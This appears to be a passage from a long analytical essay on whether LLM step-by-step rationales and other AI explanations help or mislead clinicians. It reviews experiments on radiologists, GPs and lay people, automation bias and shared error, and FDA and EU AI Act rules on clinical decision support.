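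Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a rationale lets the doctor confirm the diagnosis, it has served its purpose even if the model reached the diagnosis another way. But the doctor must know enough to recognise a good argument. The students in Khanna and colleagues' prescribing experiment may have lacked that knowledge, which radiologists reading scans are more likely to have.

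### The cost of checking

A rationale that the doctor could check is useless if she doesn't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that depends on effort and reward. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but carries the risk of being wrong. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

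*(1 − p) × d × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal an error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers *c* or raises *d*. If the AI is wrong once in five cases and checking catches half of its errors, a check is worth a tenth of the loss from an error. If the AI is wrong once in fifty cases, the same check is worth a hundredth. As an AI improves, then, its explanations must become easier to check if people are to go on checking them.

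Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a route to that exit, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people use an explanation when it saves them a lot of work. In small mazes, participants could find the exit about as easily as check the AI's route. Participants also followed wrong advice less when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent. When the part of the route beyond the wall was shown in blue, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

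One group received the route as text instead, such as "left, left, up, right, down". The text contained the same information as the highlighted line, but participants had to trace the route through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than participants who saw the line. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and the answer alone at any level of difficulty. So in this experiment, a written step-by-step explanation neither helped people catch errors nor made the errors more convincing.

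A reader checking a medical rationale also has to compare a series of written steps with the case. An experienced doctor can probably do this much faster than someone can trace fifty turns through a maze, and the doctor has far more than 50 cents at stake. But no error in a medical argument is as easy to recognise as a line through a maze wall. Researchers would need to test doctors to learn whether they find checking worthwhile.

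### 101 radiologists and GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in favour of step-by-step rationales. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a multiple-choice image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses, as they would at work, and only fully correct answers counted.

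A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model much weaker than those of late 2026. One group received GPT-4's standard output, its reply to a plain request for a diagnosis. Another received a differential diagnosis of five conditions in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The last group received one diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Spitzer and colleagues did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

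| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
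| Right diagnosis followed, explanation faulty | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation faulty | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the standard-output group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the differential-diagnosis group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Its advantage over the radiologists without AI was similar for generalists and specialists. Radiologists in all three AI groups found the advice about equally helpful, even though the step-by-step group performed best.

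Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps made radiologists better at judging whether GPT-4 was right. If so, the step-by-step group should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than the standard-output group, but it didn't. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step rationales. With the standard output, they followed an average of about 28% across five wrong cases (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation was correct). The step-by-step figure comes from only four cases and 92 judgements, so a single unusually convincing mistake could have changed it a great deal. The result therefore can't rule out a modest benefit or harm, but it does count against the large increase in overreliance that the persuasion theory might lead one to expect.

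### Where the extra accuracy came from

The step-by-step prompt changed GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation. It produced 16 right diagnoses out of 20, compared with 15 for the standard prompt. That difference could easily be chance with so few cases, but the radiologists still received one more right answer from the step-by-step prompt.

The published percentages and group sizes allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. GPT-4 was right and the radiologist agreed in about 74% of judgements in the step-by-step group and 67% in the standard-output group. That gap is about as large as the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. A little over four points of it come from GPT-4's extra right answer, and a little under three from radiologists accepting right answers more often (92% against 89%). Cases where the radiologist found the right diagnosis despite wrong advice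 added about equally to both groups' scores, although the step-by-step group had one fewer case in which GPT-4 was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy with a regression that controlled for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis, so some of the advantage may come from the rationales themselves. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the radiologists caught more errors.

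The other check kept only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with differential diagnoses and 77.6% without AI. (The paper gives two figures for the standard output, but one is the control group's. The other is 89.6%.) Step-by-step rationales no longer had a significant advantage, and differential diagnoses did slightly better. Spitzer and colleagues respond that the check discards the cases where AI support made the most difference. The check also probably can't show whether steps help people reject wrong advice. The percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and with accuracy this high, GPT-4 was probably right in all of them.

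The experiment also lacks a true answer-only control. Spitzer and colleagues describe the standard output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, yet it averaged 63 words. In their published example, a 59-year-old woman has a mass in a blind right eye and further masses in her liver. The standard output links the eye mass to a tumour and the liver masses to the spread of cancer, and gives the eye as the probable origin, so it already contains a short rationale. The experiment therefore compared long rationales with short ones, and its results may understate or overstate the effect of adding reasons to a bare answer. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the step-by-step group's lead over the standard output fell to 2.5 points.

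After another adjustment, for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, Spitzer and colleagues report a lead of 7.0 points over the standard output, which was no longer significant (P = 0.081). This result is hard to interpret because they give exactly the same estimate and interval for a comparison with the control group, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

### Did faulty steps warn the radiologists?

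The experiment offers little sign that mistakes in an explanation made radiologists more suspicious of the diagnosis, as they should have if faulty steps help reveal wrong answers. With step-by-step rationales, radiologists followed right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was faulty and 90.8% when it was correct. In the other two formats, they agreed less often when the explanation was faulty, but only when the diagnosis was right and the doubt was misplaced. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it more often if the explanation was also faulty. These comparisons involve different patients, so the explanations may not have caused the differences. Spitzer and colleagues also observe that the correctness of the explanation had limited influence on whether radiologists followed the advice.

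The rationale for the woman with the eye mass included a weak step, although its diagnosis, a melanoma that had spread from the eye, was correct. The step, headed "Pathological Confirmation", cites the removal of her eye. Surgeons had removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue, but the case description gives no laboratory result, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist who agreed with the diagnosis would have scored a point whether or not they noticed the bad step.

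Rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that the radiologists found the flaw in it either. They had the scans and may have compared GPT-4's answer with their own reading instead of examining its argument. Rejection also didn't reliably lead them to the right diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. Accepted right answers account for about 74 of those percentage points, so radiologists can have found the right diagnosis in no more than about 30% of the judgements where the step-by-step advice was wrong. They rejected GPT-4's diagnosis in 70% of those judgements, which means that in roughly four out of ten they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The combination of radiologist and GPT-4 failed Fok and Weld's standard, because the radiologists would have been more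 accurate if they had accepted all of GPT-4's diagnoses.

### Why lists of diagnoses did badly

Radiologists who received a differential diagnosis list followed its first diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong, more than twice the rate in the other groups. This was the largest difference in the experiment, and it is surprising because doctors learn to write differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too soon.

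Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of possible conditions restricts what doctors consider. They cite research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of a problem's possible causes. People tend to overestimate how complete these diagrams are, especially when the list of causes is longer. A radiologist who sees five named conditions may therefore stop looking for a sixth. A step-by-step rationale follows one line of thought, so a reader who finds a gap in it is free to consider any other condition.

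This could explain why radiologists stayed within the list, but not why they chose its first item. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was listed second, so radiologists did not need to think beyond the list.

The wording of the lists suggests another possibility. The example Spitzer and colleagues give includes explicit reasoning for each condition, although they say in their discussion that the lists lacked it. For the woman with the eye mass, GPT-4 calls metastatic carcinoma the best fit and then explains why each of the other four conditions is less likely. Such a list is an argument for its first item, with the reader's objections answered in advance. Fok and Weld's drawing of three routes, by contrast, lets readers compare the distances themselves.

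The groups also faced different mistakes, with seven wrong first answers from the differential-diagnosis prompt and four from the step-by-step prompt. Many radiologists might have made some of the additional errors unaided. Spitzer and colleagues do not report how often the control group made the same errors, and radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the 63.3% and 80.0% may include cases where the radiologist had already reached the same wrong diagnosis. The gap between formats is still large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a few cases and one way of writing a list.

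### Rules that depend on checking

Regulators have adopted a version of the same view. In the United States, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026. The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

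The FDA's idea of the basis for a recommendation is much broader than a rationale. According to the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), developers should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data and other unknowns. For the man with flank pain, a note that the software had received no blood pressure reading might be more useful than four true statements about kidney stones. The FDA also warns against overloading users with information, and says that some developers may need to test whether people can use what they are given. It does not require evidence that clinicians reject wrong recommendations for software to be exempt.

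The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance added time pressure and the level of automation to the discussion of this criterion. Software intended for the emergency doctor's decision about a possible aneurysm would probably fail it, however clear the rationale. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion and remains a regulated device, so a commercial product that did what GPT-4 did in the radiology experiment could not gain an exemption by showing its steps.

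In 2022, the FDA was concerned that automation bias may occur when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, according to NAMSA's summary of that year's guidance, *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*. Spitzer and colleagues found the opposite among radiologists when GPT-4 was wrong. The FDA relaxed its position in 2026 and does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements.

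Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028, so the duties do not yet bind the makers of such devices as of December 2026.

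In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) writes that many medical AI systems will count as high-risk under the Act, but that neither the Act nor the EU's data protection law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. A hospital could therefore supply a step-by-step rationale, a heat map or a confidence score without knowing which, if any, would help its doctors notice a mistake. Ankolekar also questions whether having a human in charge guarantees a real review, because a clinician who has already deferred to the algorithm may pass on its conclusion as her own.

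## The case that wrong advice misleads with or without a rationale

The emergency doctor might have sent her patient home even if the LLM had answered "kidney stone" and given no reasons. Once someone proposes a diagnosis, doctors tend to look for signs that fit it. On this view, most of the harm comes from the wrong answer, and adding a rationale changes little.

The view is easier to test if the rate at which clinicians end up with an AI's wrong answer is split into parts:

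*agreement with a wrong answer = shared error + effect of the answer + effect of the rationale*

Shared error is the percentage of clinicians who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. The effect of the answer is the increase in that percentage when they see only the answer, and the effect of the rationale is any further change when they also see the reasons. Suppose 35% of doctors would wrongly diagnose a stone unaided, 60% would after reading only the answer, and 65% would after reading the answer and its four steps. The rationale then accounts for five of the 65 percentage points, but a researcher who saw only the 65% figure might attribute much more of the error to it.

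Khanna and colleagues' prescribing experiment partly separates the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of its rationale. Wrong advice led students to abandon a correct first choice 64.3% of the time without a rationale and 78.7% of the time with one, so the answer alone produced about four-fifths of the effect. This fits the view that the answer matters most, though the additional 14 percentage points with a rationale are not trivial.

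### Planted errors in a trial in Pakistan

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan to measure how much wrong LLM advice harms diagnosis. The journal NEJM AI published it in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians access to the unaltered recommendations and planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations for the other half. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

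Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The reasoning score covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

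These averages include the three cases where both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three cases was twice the average gap, at about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

The trial can't show how much of this harm came from the rationales, because both groups saw them. The question in NEJM Clinician is how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", but a wrong diagnosis without a rationale might have done just as much harm, and nobody in the trial received one. The trial also had no group working without AI. In the three altered cases, one group read wrong advice while the other read GPT-4o's original advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of any help the original would have given. All 44 physicians had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it protected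 them.

### Heat maps and a biased model

An experiment from before the spread of LLMs, published in JAMA in 2023, included both of the missing comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician first assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. Every clinician saw the AI's predictions, and about half also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced it.

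For three of those six patients, the researchers used an AI model they had deliberately biased. One such model, described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults and disregard the predictions.

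| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions made clinicians less accurate even without an explanation. Clinicians who saw only the biased model's predictions were 11.3 points less accurate than when they worked alone, mostly because specificity fell, meaning that they diagnosed more conditions that the patients did not have. They were 14.2 points less accurate than with the ordinary model's predictions alone, and the other 2.9 points reflect the help that the ordinary model gave. Adding heat maps to the biased predictions recovered about two points of accuracy, a difference well within chance, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

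However, a heat map is a poor substitute for a step-by-step rationale. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the spine has to work out that the model is responding to age, whereas a written step such as "the patient is over 80, so pneumonia is likely" would make the bad reasoning obvious. Text may also do more harm than a heat map, as Kayser and colleagues found with their chest X-rays. The JAMA result is strong evidence that a wrong prediction alone misleads clinicians, but it does not show what an LLM's written argument would add.

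Two other imaging experiments also suggest that the prediction matters more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of imaging explanations, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind it. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the AI gave a category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with no supporting argument. The AI's first ten suggestions were always right, to establish its credibility. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5%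 among the most experienced.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

In response to the trial in Pakistan, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that wrong information from a colleague does similar harm. If they are right, doctors are too ready to accept advice in general, a problem that AI did not create and that removing its rationales would not solve.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already tested this directly in *Do as AI say* by showing eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Every doctor received accurate advice on six images and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half of the doctors that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both radiologists and the other doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no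 significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored the doctors to one diagnosis and led them to search the image for features that supported it. This could happen without a rationale, since a doctor who has read "kidney stone" can supply the reasons herself. The researchers also note that doctors usually ask a colleague's opinion after looking at the case themselves, and can then question the colleague, whereas software may present its answer before they have formed a view.

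The label may matter more when advice is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials but only correct advice, and doctors were more accurate when they believed an AI had written it.

One of Zwaan's own experiments fits her reply less well. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns six fictional referral letters to an emergency department. Two letters contained only the patient's main complaint, two also suggested the right diagnosis, and two suggested a plausible wrong one, such as appendicitis for a woman with a twisted ovary. The main analysis covered 39 interns. They scored 0.46 out of 1 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a right one and 0.51 with a wrong one, and none of these differences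 was significant. The wrong suggestions did not visibly reduce accuracy, but they did narrow the interns' thinking. Interns listed an average of 1.42 possible diagnoses after a wrong suggestion and 1.85 after none.

Staal and colleagues had calculated that 36 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a medium-sized one. They suggest that beginners may notice what does not fit because they work through a case more deliberately than experienced doctors. The wrong suggestion harmed doctors in one experiment but not in the other, so a colleague's mistake can do as much damage as an AI's but does not always.

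### Mistakes the doctors would have made anyway

None of these experiments measures shared error directly, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) does. The researchers ran an AI assistant in the background and hid its suggestions from some of the doctors. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers chose for difficulty. The assistant, built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, listened to every conversation and kept updating a differential diagnosis with brief rationales. The doctors could see its suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

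Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, their list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But in the 98 consultations where the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched that suggestion 56.9% of the time when it was shown and 40.4% when it was hidden. The adjusted difference of 17.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

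The 40.4% agreement with wrong advice cannot be overreliance, because those doctors never saw the AI's suggestion and made the same mistake on their own. If the doctors who saw it would have made that mistake about as often without it, shared error explains roughly 70% of their agreement with wrong advice, and the display explains the remaining 17 points. The display included both the answer and the rationales, so the 17 points combine the effects of both.

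The experiment's design may have produced some of this overlap. The assistant had only the information from the conversation, and the doctor chose the questions. If the doctor did not ask about a crucial symptom, it was missing from both of their assessments. The same thing happens when the emergency doctor describes her patient to an LLM and omits his blood pressure. The LLM's answer may then match hers because neither accounts for his blood pressure, and she may take the match as confirmation.

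The published counts also show roughly what the doctors gave up. The figures below for right diagnoses and other wrong ones come from subtraction, and they assume that whenever the assistant was right, a doctor's right first diagnosis counted as a match.

| First diagnosis when the assistant was wrong | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong diagnosis as the assistant | 19 (40.4%) | 29 (56.9%) |
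| Another wrong diagnosis | 14 (29.8%) | 16 (31.4%) |
| Right diagnosis | 14 (29.8%) | 6 (11.8%) |
| **Consultations** | **47** | **51** |

When the wrong suggestion was visible, doctors were right less than half as often, and the share of other mistakes hardly changed. This is consistent with the display drawing some doctors away from the right answer. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not plan this comparison. The display could also have changed what the doctors asked, and therefore which cases the assistant got wrong.

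By the same counts, doctors' first diagnoses matched the assistant's correct suggestions in 64% of consultations where they were hidden and 82% where they were shown. Showing the suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 points when the assistant was right and 16 when it was wrong, which gives little sign that doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

A high rate of agreement with wrong advice is hard to interpret without a comparison in which the advice is hidden. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians judge 21 short cases each. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, despite rating their trust in the wrong ones lower on average. The researchers did not record what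 participants would have decided alone, so some of the 50% may be mistakes they would have made anyway. The researchers also did not vary the explanations, so their result can't show what rationales do.

### When a doctor should defer

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the right response to AI advice depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are and on whether they make different mistakes. Those two factors create four situations, illustrated here with invented numbers for 100 cases.

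| | Doctor right | AI right | Only doctor right | Only AI right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI much more accurate | 75 | 95 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Doctor much more accurate | 95 | 75 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Equally accurate, different mistakes | 80 | 80 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Equally accurate, same mistakes | 80 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

If the AI is much more accurate, a doctor who relies on her own diagnosis to correct it can fix only two cases, and she does net harm if she overrides more than two right answers. Accepting the AI's answers may then be her best policy, even if it looks like automation bias. According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA in August 2026 went further and argued that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, too, the radiologists would have scored higher by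 accepting everything GPT-4 proposed.

If the doctor is much more accurate than the assistant, she should usually keep her own diagnosis. Doctors in the Madrid simulation may have lost accuracy on easy cases by not doing so. In the easiest quarter of consultations, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant than without it, while in the hardest quarter it was 43.9 points higher. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because they defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors had done. Cases that those doctors missed partly through bad luck would seem to improve with the assistant even if it had no effect.

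Combining a doctor's judgment with an AI's helps most when the two are equally accurate but make different mistakes. A doctor who could settle every disagreement correctly would be right in 98 cases out of 100. When she and the AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a rationale is useful if it helps her find out which. The doctors in Madrid fell well short of settling every disagreement correctly. In the 120 consultations where the advice was hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis, the assistant's leading suggestion, or both were right 72.5% of the time. Doctors who could see the suggestions put the right diagnosis first only 56.4% of the time.

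When the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes, always choosing the better of their two answers would raise her accuracy only from 80% to 82%. An answer they agree on is also less likely to be right: 81% of the time if they give the same wrong diagnosis whenever both are wrong, compared with 97% if their mistakes differ. A better rationale would not help much, because the doctor already believes the conclusion. She needs new information, such as an ultrasound scan of the man's aorta, but the AI's agreement about the kidney stone gives her less reason to order one.

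## Whether clinical expertise protects the reader

If the man with flank pain had typed his own symptoms into an LLM, he would have had no medical knowledge to check the answer "kidney stone" against. The emergency doctor has seen both stones and aneurysms and may notice that low blood pressure doesn't fit a stone, so her knowledge should protect her. The largest experiment on the question appears to confirm this, but it is weak evidence because the doctors in it found the task so hard that wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate.

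### The same displays for lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how lay people and physicians used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI, describing the journal version, reports the same main results for lay people, rounded to 13% and 21%.

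The 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the images. The 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for an average of six years, had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. The AI was right about 79% of the time on this task. The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

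Each participant saw one of four displays: the AI's prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by an LLM. Some participants made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

An image model made all the diagnoses. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, then justified each one in a few bullet points. These were short explanations written after the diagnosis, not step-by-step rationales. GPT-4V was instructed to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

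| Change in lay people's accuracy (points) | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM explanations gave lay people the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong, as the persuasion theory predicts. Neither the gain nor the loss differed significantly from that with a bare prediction (P = 0.183 and 0.108). But the gap between results with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with LLM explanations (P = 0.032), which is better evidence that the text made people follow the AI more. Most of the harm still came from the wrong prediction, which caused a loss of 14.6 points even without an explanation. If these effects stayed constant, LLM explanations would lead to better results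 than bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people still gained more from LLM text than from heat maps or similar images. GPT-4V tended to cite textbook signs of disease that were faint or ambiguous in the image, though it rarely invented features. When the AI called one harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" can change what a reader sees in an unclear picture.

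### How much accuracy the physicians had to lose

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu attributes this to clinicians comparing the AI's answer with a diagnosis they have already formed, which helps them notice a bad explanation. Lay people, according to Xu, may base their whole opinion on the AI's explanation.

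The result is weak evidence for that claim, which may still be true. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and their list of three contained the right one 16.1% of the time. Only about half of them diagnosed the images before seeing the AI's advice, so they made roughly 190 before-and-after judgements in which the AI was wrong. If they were right in 11.5% of those at first, wrong advice could have turned only about 22 right answers into wrong ones, or five or six for each display.

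Accuracy also stays the same when a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another. Suppose the AI misdiagnoses 100 images and physicians initially get 12 of them right. If they then replaced 60 of their 88 wrong diagnoses with the AI's wrong diagnosis, they would still have 12 right. Xu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, though they illustrate cases in which physicians made an error by following the AI.

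The physicians' gains give a rough idea of how often they adopted the AI's answers. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first 21.5 percentage points more often and included it somewhere in their list 43.5 points more often. If all the improvement came from images where the AI was right, physicians who had missed the right diagnosis put the AI's answer first about 30% of the time and listed it about 65% of the time. Some probably recognised the right diagnosis once they saw it, but unless recognition explains nearly all of these cases, they must also have added many of the AI's wrong diagnoses to their lists.

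The comparison with medical students has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing every image the AI missed, and would then count as deferential. The measure therefore reflects skill as well as deference, which also helps explain why deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw the AI.

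Physicians improved by 25.8 points with a prediction alone and by 17.7 points with an LLM explanation. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the LLM to 4.4 points better, although Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation.

LLM explanations seemed to make physicians better at judging whether their own answers were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with the explanations and 0.084 without AI. Physicians kept this benefit when the AI was wrong, but among lay people, explanations of wrong predictions weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. The benefit could matter more than a small change in accuracy, because a doctor who feels unsure when she is wrong is more likely to order another test. However, the reported P value of 0.010 implies that the correlation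 of 0.494 was calculated from only about 26 data points.

### When physicians saw the AI first

Among physicians shown LLM explanations, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own than when they diagnosed first. This was the largest such increase for any display. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that even physicians are at risk if they read an explanation before forming a view.

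After adjustment for differences between the physicians, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by 12.1 points, which was not significant (P = 0.150). This result also relies on the same measure, which can count a physician who ignored the AI as deferential. Physicians' final accuracy differed by only two points between the two orders after adjustment (P = 0.572). Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant either. The preprint's abstract nevertheless reports that both groups did worse with wrong advice when the AI came first.

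### Experienced doctors with more to lose

Other experiments tested doctors on tasks they were better at. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students on 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants decided whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it, or had an acute infection. They then saw the same images in a different order, with probability scores from a fictitious AI. The scores pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three images and came with no rationale.

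| Accuracy on the three images where the AI was wrong | Alone | With AI | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Physicians, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% |
| Physicians, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% |
| Physicians, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |

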